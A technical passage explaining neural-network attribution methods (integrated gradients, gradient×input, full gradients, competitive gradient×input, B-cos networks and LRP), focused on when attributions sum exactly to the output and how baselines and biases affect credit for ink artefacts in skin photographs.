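- Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, fits the attributions by a regression that has the total as a constraint, so the sum is right however few combinations of pixels the user tries.

A completeness error of zero is thus no evidence that somebody has sampled enough orders.

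Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the data and usually evaluates the gradient at one random point on the line from each baseline to the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) points out that expected gradients is not complete with a single draw. For the function $h$ with its baseline held at zero, one draw gives an attribution of 2 if the point falls on the first half of the line and 0 if it falls on the second, and only the average over many draws approaches 1.

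### The error from a finite number of steps

Software cannot evaluate the gradient everywhere on the line. It takes $m$ points and averages:

$$\hat a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \partial_i f(\gamma(k/m)).$$

The error from replacing an integral with a finite sum like this is the quadrature error. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, write out the proof that it equals the completeness error. Add the approximate attributions over all pixels and apply the chain rule at each of the $m$ points:

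$$\sum_i \hat a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha))\Big|_{\alpha = k/m}.$$

This finite sum approximates an integral that equals $f(x) - f(x')$ exactly. The sum can differ from that value only because of the approximation and rounding.

With ten steps, $h$ has a gradient of 1 at four of the points and 0 at the other six (software usually takes the gradient at the kink as 0), so the attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. A hundred steps give 0.98. Evaluating the gradient in the middle of each step rather than at its end gives exactly 1 with ten steps, although on real networks the midpoint rule only reduces the error. The choice of rule matters more for sums over thousands of photographs than for a single map. When the gradient tends to shrink along the line, as it does if the network saturates, end-of-step sums are too low in every photograph, and adding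 more photographs does not average out the error.

The completeness error can also be zero when the artefact sum is wrong. For example, if $f = h(x_1) - h(x_2)$, both inputs are 2 and the second is the inked pixel, ten steps give attributions of 0.8 and −0.8. These sum to the correct total of 0, but the ink's attribution is off by a fifth. The clinic can test the artefact sum more directly by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the sum changes.

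The number of steps needed depends on the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the required total, and they advised developers to check the sum and add steps if the gap was larger. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which was highly non-linear.

Hesse and colleagues chose 128 steps for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They computed maps with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps for the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured how far the attributions were from those with 300 steps. This tests whether the individual attributions have converged, which the sum alone can't show. But relying on the earlier advice, they treated the 300-step map as correct, so the test would miss any error that map shares with the others.

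In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) applied integrated gradients to a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, such as what material the small cyan sphere has. They used the midpoint rule and raised the number of steps for each image separately, from 300 to 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and finally 30,000, until the completeness error was below 1% of the required total. They discarded the images that still failed. Discarding them is reasonable for comparing saliency methods, but it could bias a sum over a dataset, since the network may well handle those images differently.

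Changing the network can remove the problem altogether. Feng and colleagues built a classifier for graphs, such as molecules, out of additions, multiplications and squares, so its output is a polynomial. With four layers of squaring, the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree 15 at most, and a classical rule called Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates any such polynomial exactly from eight well-chosen points. The completeness error fell to the level of rounding, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network on all five datasets. The guarantee does not extend to networks with ReLUs, or to softmax probabilities. (For networks without constant terms, Hesse and colleagues show that a single gradient is enough with a zero baseline.)

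### Relative error when the total is small

Arras and colleagues' 1% is a relative error, the completeness error divided by the size of the required total. This ratio becomes very large when the photograph and the baseline get nearly the same score. Suppose three photographs have totals of 2, 1.5 and 0.01, and completeness errors of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.02. The relative errors are 1%, 1% and 200%, with a mean of 67%. The third photograph would fail the 1% test, although its completeness error is the same as the first's.

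Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid this by pooling. They add up the absolute errors over all $N$ samples and divide by the sum of the absolute totals:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^N \left|\sum_i \hat a_i(x^{(j)}) - \big(f(x^{(j)}) - f(x'^{(j)})\big)\right|}{\sum_{j=1}^N \left|f(x^{(j)}) - f(x'^{(j)})\right|}.$$

For the three photographs, the pooled ratio is 0.055 / 3.51, or 1.6%. This ratio mostly reflects the samples with large totals, so it is sensible to report the distribution of the absolute errors as well. Michiels and colleagues report both for one of their synthetic settings. For their two gene-activity datasets, where totals near zero are more common, they report only the absolute errors.

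On synthetic data, with 100 steps, ordinary integrated gradients had a pooled error below one part in ten million. The model was linear, so the gradient was the same at every step and there was no quadrature error. The modified version, which passes credit back from an input to the inputs that influence it, had errors between 0.14% and 0.20%. It also has to estimate how each input moves along the path, which is a second source of error. Its error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, as expected if both sources are numerical. With a neural network and real gene data, the median absolute errors were about 0.003 for the ordinary method and 0.07 for the modified one.

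### What the baseline and the path control

Many researchers dislike the straight line from black, because the images on it are darkened photographs that the classifier never saw in training and its gradients there may be unreliable. Several recent methods replace it with curved paths from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that such methods usually change two things at once, the baseline and the route from it. They write any path as

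$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the detour from the straight line. The two endpoints fix the total, $f(x) - f(x')$. A detour can only move credit from some pixels to others, and the gains and losses cancel exactly.

The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the product $x_1 x_2$ evenly between the two inputs. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because the product stays at zero until $x_2$ moves. The path matters because the effect of one input depends on the other. In an additive model, where each pixel contributes separately to the output, every path gives the same attributions.

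Kavak and Wachinger then tested the two choices separately, on three datasets and two classifiers. Straightening the curved paths while keeping their endpoints maintained or improved the quality of the maps. Many of the generative methods also compute a separate noise baseline for each photograph. When Kavak and Wachinger shuffled these baselines among the photographs, the maps did better on a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels first. The best method overall used no generator and averaged straight-line maps over several random-noise baselines. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. These measures concern which pixels matter and where they lie, so the results are only indirect evidence about sums.

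One of the diffusion-based methods they examined, DDPath, is not complete at all. Its published algorithm averages the gradients along the path without multiplying them by the change in the pixels at each step:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla f(x_t) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla f(x_t)\cdot(x_{t+1} - x_t),$$

where the product on the right is taken pixel by pixel. Without that factor the result is an average gradient and not an amount of output, and in the three-pixel model it would be the same for every photograph. Kavak and Wachinger compare it to SmoothGrad. They add that the path has no guarantee of ending at the photograph, so even the correct formula might explain some other image's score. No official code exists, so this finding rests on the algorithm as printed.

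The endpoint also needs care in Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, which moves from a wide cloud of noisy images to a narrow cloud around the photograph and explains the change in the average output. The attributions are complete for that average. If some noise remains at the end, as in their main experiments, the attributions sum to the average score of slightly noisy copies of the photograph minus the average score over the wide cloud. The average for the slightly noisy copies can differ from the score that the clinic's software displays.

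### Totals across several images

If every photograph has the same baseline, completeness subtracts the same constant from each output. The sum over $N$ photographs is

$$\sum_{j=1}^N \sum_i a_i(x^{(j)}) = \sum_{j=1}^N f(x^{(j)}) - N f(x').$$

When two photographs share a baseline, their attribution totals differ by exactly as much as their outputs, whatever the baseline's output. For example, if the photographs have log-odds of 2.0 and 1.0 and the baseline has −0.5, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so both the outputs and the totals differ by 1.0.

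If each photograph's baseline is instead a blurred copy of itself, and the copies score 1.6 and −0.5, the totals become 0.4 and 1.5, so the photograph with the lower log-odds has the larger total. Both maps are complete, but their totals measure how much blurring lowered each score, which may have little to do with how the two photographs compare. An image-specific baseline can still be the right choice when the difference between the image and its baseline is of interest. For example, if the baseline is a copy of the photograph with clean skin in place of the ink, the total measures the effect of that replacement on the score.

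With random baselines, the subtracted average varies slightly between photographs if the software draws 16 new noise images for each one. Reusing the same 16 images for every photograph keeps the average constant. The same applies to the images SHAP averages over.

The constant is rarely zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, fed a completely black image to an object detector and still got boxes and class scores. They argue for choosing a baseline image and using the model's output on it as the reference, since finding an image that produces a chosen output is very hard. They also want to judge saliency methods by the attribution error, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the value it should equal. This is a sensible way to check the total, but it is too weak to be the only test, because both divisions of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ have zero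 error.

### Dark ink and a black baseline

In the three-pixel model, a black baseline made dark ink count as nearly absent. The same happens in any integrated-gradients map, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is tiny for a pixel nearly as dark as the baseline, so the pixel's attribution is small unless the gradient is very large. Kavak and Wachinger call this baseline blindness.

Take a model that looks for a dark mark next to bright skin. It computes the log-odds of "malignant" as

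$$f = 5\,(x_{\text{skin}} - x_{\text{ink}}),$$

where $x_{\text{ink}}$ is the brightness of a spot that may have ink on it and $x_{\text{skin}}$ is that of the skin beside it. Without ink, both are 0.7 and the output is 0. Ink darkens the spot to 0.02 and raises the output to 3.4, so the ink is responsible for all of it. The table gives the attributions under three uniform baselines.

| Baseline | Inked spot | Skin beside it | Sum |
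|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Skin colour (0.7) | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The model's output is zero at all three baselines, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and all three maps are exactly complete. But with the black baseline, the artefact sum is −0.1, because the method assigns the credit to the bright skin next to the ink, outside the artefact mask. Shapley values would be the same because the model is additive.

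If the model responds only to the darkness of the spot, the map instead gives the ink almost no credit. With $f = 3.5 - 5x_{\text{ink}}$, the output is again 0 without ink and 3.4 with it. The black image scores 3.5 because it is also dark at the spot. Completeness subtracts this score, which already includes the ink's effect, so the attributions sum to only 3.4 − 3.5 = −0.1.

A pixel that is equally black in the baseline and the input may get zero attribution even if a different path is used. If each pixel moves only towards its final value, as it does on the straight line and in Shapley orders, this pixel never changes and gets exactly zero. A path that changes the pixel's value and then restores it can give it some attribution, but the amount depends on the path.

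Dark areas in published maps are worth re-examining for this reason. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The inside of the lesions got negative attributions and the edge got positive ones, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but where a lesion is darker than the tissue around it, a network that compares the two would produce a similar pattern, as in the first row of the table.

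The measurements by Arras and colleagues suggest that the effect can be large. With a black baseline, on average 0.27 of the heat in the map fell on the object in question, compared with 0.71 with a grey baseline made from the average colour of the training images. Part of the gain arises because the scenes have a plain grey background, which is irrelevant to the task and gets little credit with a grey baseline. A grey object that mattered would also get too little credit, just as dark ink does with a black baseline.

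The colour of an all-zero image depends on how a program scales pixel values. Arras and colleagues scaled brightness from 0 to 1, so their zero image was black. Murphy and Shrestha normalised their photographs with ImageNet's averages, which makes a zero image roughly mid-grey.

A single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, and averaging over noise baselines only partly fixes this. In a linear model, the average attribution over many baselines equals the attribution under the average baseline. With Kavak and Wachinger's noise, which is centred on mid-grey, the inked spot in the table would get 2.4 and a mid-grey pixel would still get nothing.

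For the clinic, skin colour is a better reference than black, because people who ask about ink want to compare it with bare skin. But if the whole dataset shares one skin colour as its reference, bare skin that is lighter or darker than the reference also receives attributions, and ink on dark skin receives more than the change it made warrants. Matching the baseline to each patient fixes this, but the constant subtracted from the total then differs between patients.

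## Gradient×input and its competitive version

Integrated gradients takes dozens or hundreds of gradients per photograph. Gradient×input takes one, at the image itself, and multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient×input comes from DeepLIFT's first write-up, and Ancona and colleagues note that it was originally meant to sharpen saliency maps. More elaborate methods are closely related to it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a smooth enough model, any method with completeness, linearity and sensitivity equals gradient×input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear.

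In the three-pixel model, gradient×input gives the attributions in the black-baseline row of the table, (1.8, 1.0, −0.8), which are complete. In a deep network, the completeness of gradient×input depends on the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs.

### The proof for networks without biases

Take a network whose neurons compute weighted sums and pass them through a ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, with every bias set to zero. Now multiply all the pixel values by some $k > 0$. The weighted sums in the first layer grow by the factor $k$, and so do the ReLU outputs, because $\max(0, kz) = k\max(0, z)$. The second layer therefore receives inputs $k$ times as large, and the same thing happens there and in every later layer. Average pooling and max pooling pass the factor on too. The output is

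$$f(kx) = k\,f(x).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $k$. By the chain rule, the left side gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(kx)$, and the right side gives $f(x)$. Setting $k = 1$ yields

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

This holds wherever the gradient exists, which is everywhere except on the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off. Such a network gives an all-zero image a score of zero, so the attributions also sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ when that image is the baseline $x'$.

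Differentiating $f(kx) = k f(x)$ with respect to a pixel instead shows that the gradient is the same at $kx$ as at $x$. Its average along the straight line from zero to the image is therefore just the gradient at the image, which is why Hesse and colleagues need only one gradient to get integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They compared the two methods on three ImageNet classifiers. Relative to integrated gradients, the attributions differed by 79% to 98% on average when the classifiers had biases, and by at most 1.2% when they didn't. The smaller difference comes from the finite number of integration steps.

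"Zero" here means zero at the network's input. If a program first subtracts an average colour from the photograph, the baseline is mid-grey rather than black.

### What the biases add

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the proof to networks with biases by turning each bias into an input. A neuron that adds a bias $b$ gives the same result as a neuron without a bias that has one more input, fixed at 1, with weight $b$. Rewritten this way, the network has no biases, and the proof applies to the pixels and the extra inputs together. Each extra input contributes its value, 1, times its derivative, which works out to $b_j\,\partial f/\partial b_j$. The result is the full-gradient identity:

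$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

The first term is the sum of the gradient×input attributions. The second is therefore exactly the amount by which that sum misses the output.

For a network with a single neuron, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, no single scale factor converts the sum of the gradient×input attributions into the output. At (1, 1) the attributions are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, but the output is 2. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum is 1.5 and the output is 0.5, and at (10, 10) the sum is 30 and the output is 29. The sum is therefore 1.5, 3 and about 1.03 times the output, respectively.

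Subtracting 1 from each sum would work for these three inputs, since the bias term is −1 for all of them. It fails at (0.2, 0.2), where the neuron is off and the output, the attributions and the bias term are all zero. In a deep network, the bias term varies between images because different images activate different sets of neurons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a network that kept only its bias term still classified over 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If the bias term had been the same for every image, accuracy would have been about 1%, since the dataset has 100 classes.

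The bias term can also receive credit that seems to belong to a pixel. The function $h(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ from the section on integrated gradients is flat at $x = 2$, so gradient×input assigns zero to the input. Full gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the leading constant. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to choosing a baseline, but it would not help the clinic if $x$ were an inked pixel, because credit assigned to a constant has no location to compare with the artefact mask.

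The full-gradient total also differs from the total that completeness with a baseline requires. Sarpong and Commey point out that it includes the output on the all-zero image, which is 0.9 in the three-pixel model. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) arranges the pixel and bias terms in a matrix with one row per class, one column per input value and a last column for all the biases, so that each row sums to that class's logit. This layout is convenient for the clinic because it keeps the unassigned amount visible.

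Biases also come from parts of the network that nobody labels as such. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's signal and divides by its standard deviation, and at test time both are fixed numbers from training. The subtraction then acts as a constant. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes the effective bias as

$$\beta - \gamma\,\frac{\text{mean}}{\sqrt{\text{var}+\epsilon}},$$

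where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learnt and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$, a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the effective bias is −1.4, fourteen times the size of the learnt one. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Grabska-Barwińska's survey of over 20 ImageNet classifiers is consistent with this. Setting the biases to zero ruined the networks that use batch normalisation, but five of the six that don't use it lost less than 1% in accuracy. ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, gave a logit of 18.3 for a photograph of a gazelle. The sums of gradient×activation (the same product, taken at an inner layer) were far from 18.3, and for many layers they were negative.

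Curved activation functions also add implicit biases. At an input of 2, tanh outputs 0.96, but its slope there times the input is only 0.14, so the remaining 0.82 counts as bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret also turn the identity into a heat map, called FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling each layer's maps to between 0 and 1, enlarging them and adding them up. The resulting map no longer preserves the exact total. They call it approximate and recommend choosing the processing to suit the test. To keep the exact total, the clinic would have to work with the unprocessed terms.

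### Logits of different labels in one image

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, argue that gradient×input is approximately complete in practice, "up to a scaling factor", even when a ReLU network has biases. They ran VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels, on one randomly selected image and plotted the sum of the attributions against the logit for different labels. The sums rose roughly in a straight line with the logits. Gupta and Arora add that there is no theory for this approximate completeness.

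This evidence suits their purpose of comparing the maps of different labels for the same image. It doesn't establish that sums from different images are comparable, because each image could have its own line. Suppose the single neuron from before, with output $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, feeds three labels whose logits are $h$, $2h$ and $-h$.

| Image | Logits | Attribution sums | Sum divided by logit |
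|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1.5, 3, −1.5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 4, −2 | 3, 6, −3 | 1.5 |
| (10, 10) | 29, 58, −29 | 30, 60, −30 | 1.03 |

Within each image, the points lie on a straight line. But a sum of 3 corresponds to a logit of 1 in the first image and a logit of 2 in the second. If the clinic added ink attributions from these two images, those from the first would count twice as much as those from the second.

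Measurements by Grabska-Barwińska on the closely related VGG-16 may explain the straight line. Removing the biases multiplied an image's logits by nearly the same factor for all 1,000 labels. This factor, fitted separately for each image, was always below 1. The maps before and after removal had correlations above 0.95 at every layer. In the bias-free network, the sums equal the logits exactly. If the original maps are close to the bias-free ones up to scale, their sums should be roughly proportional to the original logits, with a factor specific to each image.

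In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether summed attributions track the logit from image to image. For each of 20 random labels, they correlated the label's logit across every image in ImageNet's validation set with the sum of gradient×activation at each ReLU layer, and with the sum of gradient×input at the pixels. They did this on several networks. The correlation was close to its maximum at most inner layers but dropped drastically at the pixels. Batch normalisation lowered the correlation considerably.

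The identity offers a partial explanation for this pattern, because attributions at an inner layer miss only the biases of the layers above it, while those at the pixels miss the biases of the whole network. Hamblin and colleagues suspected that the cause was the non-linear relation between pixel brightness and the later layers.

A high correlation over many images means that roughly one line fits them all, which a single-image plot cannot test. Correlation doesn't measure the line's slope or intercept, so the sums can still differ from the logits. The clinic might therefore do better with attributions at an inner layer, though their grid would be coarser, as with class activation maps.

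### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora wanted approximate completeness because they were trying to solve a different problem, which was that gradient×input does badly on two sanity checks for saliency methods. Adebayo and colleagues proposed these checks in 2018. Randomising the network's weights should change the map, and so should retraining the network on shuffled labels. Gradient×input does badly on both because multiplying by the image makes the image's outlines appear in the map, even if the gradient is noise.

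Gupta and Arora noticed that many pixels get positive attributions for several labels at once. They treat each attribution as a pixel's vote for a label, and discard votes that another label received more strongly. Votes for different labels need a common scale for this, and approximate completeness within the image is meant to supply it. The algorithm, competitive gradient×input, works as follows:

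1. Compute the gradient×input map of every label's logit.
2. Pick the label to explain, usually the predicted one, and go through its map value by value (a colour pixel has three values, which compete separately).
3. If the attribution is positive, keep it only if no other label has a higher one at that place.
4. If it is negative, keep it only if no other label has a lower one at that place.
5. Set everything else to zero.

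Suppose there are two labels, with maps (3, 2, −1) and (1, 2.5, −2). In the first label's map, the 3 stays because it is larger than the second label's 1. The 2 is set to zero because the second label's 2.5 is larger, and the −1 is set to zero because the second label's −2 is more negative. The map becomes (3, 0, 0), and its sum falls from 4 to 3. If the original map was complete, the new one has a completeness error of −1.

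The sum can also rise. With maps (3, 2, −5) and (1, 1, −6), the first label keeps the 3 and the 2 but loses the −5, so its sum goes from 0 to 5. The result also depends on which labels the classifier has. In the original example, adding a third label with the map (4, 0, 0) would remove the 3 from the first label's map and leave that map blank, although the first label's logit would not change.

Competitive maps still depend on any offset that all the logits share. If such an offset adds 3 to the third pixel's attribution for both labels, the maps become (3, 2, 2) and (1, 2.5, 1). The first label now keeps the third pixel, and its sum rises from 3 to 5, though the classifier's diagnosis and confidence are unchanged.

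The competitive version performed as Gupta and Arora had hoped on the sanity checks. When they randomised single layers of VGG-19, the competitive map for a photograph of a bird went almost blank whichever layer they chose, while the gradient×input map still showed the bird. They also trained AlexNet on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until its accuracy exceeded 98%. The outline of a 3 was still visible in the gradient×input map, but not in the competitive one. Applying the same competition to LRP maps on VGG-16 greatly reduced the bird's outline.

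Their explanation is that with random gradients and $k$ labels, each label is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so the chosen label keeps that pixel with probability $1/k$. The chosen label also keeps negative attributions when its score is the lowest, which roughly doubles the probability, but with 1,000 labels it is still only about 0.2%. With two labels, if the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chosen label keeps three quarters of the pixels. The method might therefore pass the checks less easily on a two-class skin classifier.

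### How much of the total survives

The sum of a competitive map isn't generally the logit, but Gupta and Arora argue that "some kind of approximate completeness" remains. They consider a simplified model with two labels:

- The gradient $g_1$ of the chosen logit and the image $x$ are random vectors, subject to $g_1 \cdot x \ge \delta$, where $\delta$ stands for the logit. On real data they find $\delta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for the chosen label, after scaling both vectors to about unit length. Unrelated vectors with 10,000 entries would give about 0.01.
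- Half the pixels carry features that both labels use, and there the gradients of the two labels overlap strongly. In the other half, the gradients are unrelated.

Before competition, each half contributes about $\delta/2$ to the chosen label's sum. The shared half contributes only about $\delta/4$ to the second label's sum, so the chosen label has an advantage there. Calculating the sum after competition exactly would require a difficult integral, so it was estimated by simulation, averaging over 100 samples. At least $c_1\delta/2$ remained from the shared half and at least $c_2\delta/2$ from the other half, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The surviving sum is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the logit.

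They add that real gradients concentrate on few pixels. If each label has most of its score on 20% of the pixels, and these sets are unrelated, two labels both have high scores on only 4% of the image (0.2 × 0.2). But their maps of a digit show that labels share many pixels, so the real overlap is probably larger.

The simulation makes it plausible that competition doesn't erase the map of a trained network, but it is much weaker support for adding maps together. It uses two labels, where ImageNet has 1,000, and random vectors instead of photographs. Even if the bound held for real images, it would allow one photograph to keep 30% of its total and another 80%. Pfau and colleagues used the competitive method on ink in skin photographs, where such differences would change each photograph's weight in the result.

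### Removing the biases

If biases cause the completeness error, one remedy is to build the classifier without them. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers from scratch, each with and without biases. The table gives their top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | With biases | Without biases | Loss (points) |
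|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 (a variant without normalisation) | 92.56 | 91.12 | 1.44 |

They found the small losses somewhat surprising because earlier work had described biases as important for accuracy. They advise testing the effect on one's own model first.

You can also remove the biases from a trained network. Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to zero, retraining the networks along the way to match their original outputs. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance and ResNet-50 over 99%, even though simply deleting the biases destroys it. For the gazelle, the attributions now summed to the new logit, 20.2, at every layer.

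Grabska-Barwińska nevertheless concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability, because the best heat maps from ResNet-50 didn't improve in a test that removed pixels in order of importance until the predicted label changed. That test measured how the pixels were ranked, not whether their attributions can be added up.

In a bias-free network, halving the contrast of a photograph (by halving its values at the network's input) halves every logit and every attribution. Hesse and colleagues present this as an advantage because the ranking of the labels stays the same. Their bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy on low-contrast images, while the ordinary AlexNet lost a great deal of accuracy. Because attributions shrink with contrast, a low-contrast photograph of a lesion adds less to the total for the clinic's dataset than a higher-contrast photograph of the same lesion. The artefact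 share is the same in both photographs because it is a ratio.

### Later bias-free designs

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, take a less favourable view of simply deleting biases. They write that the resulting models can lose significant performance and that their maps are often hard for people to read. They build on B-cos networks, which replace each weighted sum with

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}\cdot x,$$

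where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how well the input matches the weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, and training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that a person can recognise.

With the cosine factors held fixed for a given image, the network reduces to a single matrix $W(x)$, and its output is $W(x)\,x$. A pixel's attribution is its entry in the matrix times its value. $W(x)$ differs from the gradient because the cosine factors themselves depend on the pixels. For one neuron with $w = (1, 0)$, $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. The B-cos attributions are 1.8 and 0, while gradient×input gives about 2.95 and −1.15. Both pairs sum to 1.8, in the case of gradient×input because doubling the input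 still doubles the output. Gradient×input gives the second pixel a negative attribution, although its weight is zero, because increasing that pixel lowers the cosine.

Learnt constants in the normalisation layers would make the sum inexact, so *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) removes them. It also extends the design to transformers for images. Arya and colleagues then converted pretrained networks into B-cos networks by deleting the biases, raising $B$ to 2 and fine-tuning. The converted networks were often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. They reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies the approach to networks that process graphs.

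*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also held the non-linear factors fixed, in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, without retraining them. For a given text, multiplying the input by the resulting matrix reproduced the model's output vector with an error of about a millionth of the output's spread. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output, so plain gradient×input is not complete on these transformers.

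The original B-cos networks also take six values per pixel, the three colours and their complements: $(r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b)$. This encoding is meant to let the matrix be displayed in colour, but it also matters for ink, because a black pixel enters as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can receive attribution. The networks that Arya and colleagues converted still subtract the average colour from the input, so a pixel of exactly that colour is zero in all six values and receives no attribution.

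## Layer-wise relevance propagation and measured conservation

Because of biases, gradient×input attributions don't sum to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back one layer at a time, giving each neuron a score called its relevance. The relevance that reaches a pixel is that pixel's attribution. Adding up the relevance at each layer shows where the total changes.

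### Two layers with numbers

Suppose neuron $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from the neurons or pixels below it. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

For each neuron $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so the layer below gets exactly what the layer above had.

In an example network, two pixels with values $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$ feed two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) = 4$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3$. The output is $f = 3h_1 - h_2 = 9$.

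| Layer | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Hidden neurons | 12, −3 | 9 |
| Pixels | 2, 7 | 9 |

The hidden neurons contributed 12 and −3 to the output, so these are their shares. Each pixel contributed 2 to $h_1$, so each gets 6 of its 12. They contributed 4 and −1 to $h_2$, so its −3 splits into −4 and +1. The first pixel ends up with 6 − 4 = 2 and the second with 6 + 1 = 7.

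Gradient×input also gives 2 and 7. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever all the activation functions are ReLUs, so basic LRP has the same problems with biases. With other activation functions, LRP in effect replaces the slope with the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. This removes the error that gradient×input makes on tanh, but it causes problems with the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero. If contributions of 1.01 and −1 reach a sigmoid neuron whose relevance equals its output of 0.50, the rule passes on 50.75 and −50.25, which add up to the correct total but are useless as attributions. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful maps on networks with sigmoids, and suspected that this ratio was the cause.

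### Biases and epsilon

If we add a bias of 1 to $h_1$, it outputs 5, the network outputs 12, and the relevance of $h_1$ is 15. If the denominator includes the bias, as in the version that Ancona and colleagues use, each pixel gets two fifths of the 15 and the bias gets the remaining fifth. The pixels again end up with 2 and 7, so their sum is 3 less than the output.

If the denominator omits the bias, each pixel gets half of the 15. The final attributions are 3.5 and 8.5, which sum to 12. This removes the completeness error, but only by attributing the effect of the bias, a constant, to the pixels.

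The denominator usually also contains a small number $\epsilon$, with the same sign as the weighted sum, to avoid dividing by zero. Without a bias, a neuron whose contributions sum to $z$ then passes on the fraction

$$\frac{|z|}{|z| + \epsilon}$$

of its relevance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 99.8% when $z = 4$ and 50% when $z = 0.01$. The loss varies from photograph to photograph, because the weighted sums do.

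Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*, applied LRP to networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider. They note that biases break conservation and that a large $\epsilon$ absorbs relevance. For their convolutional layers they used another rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

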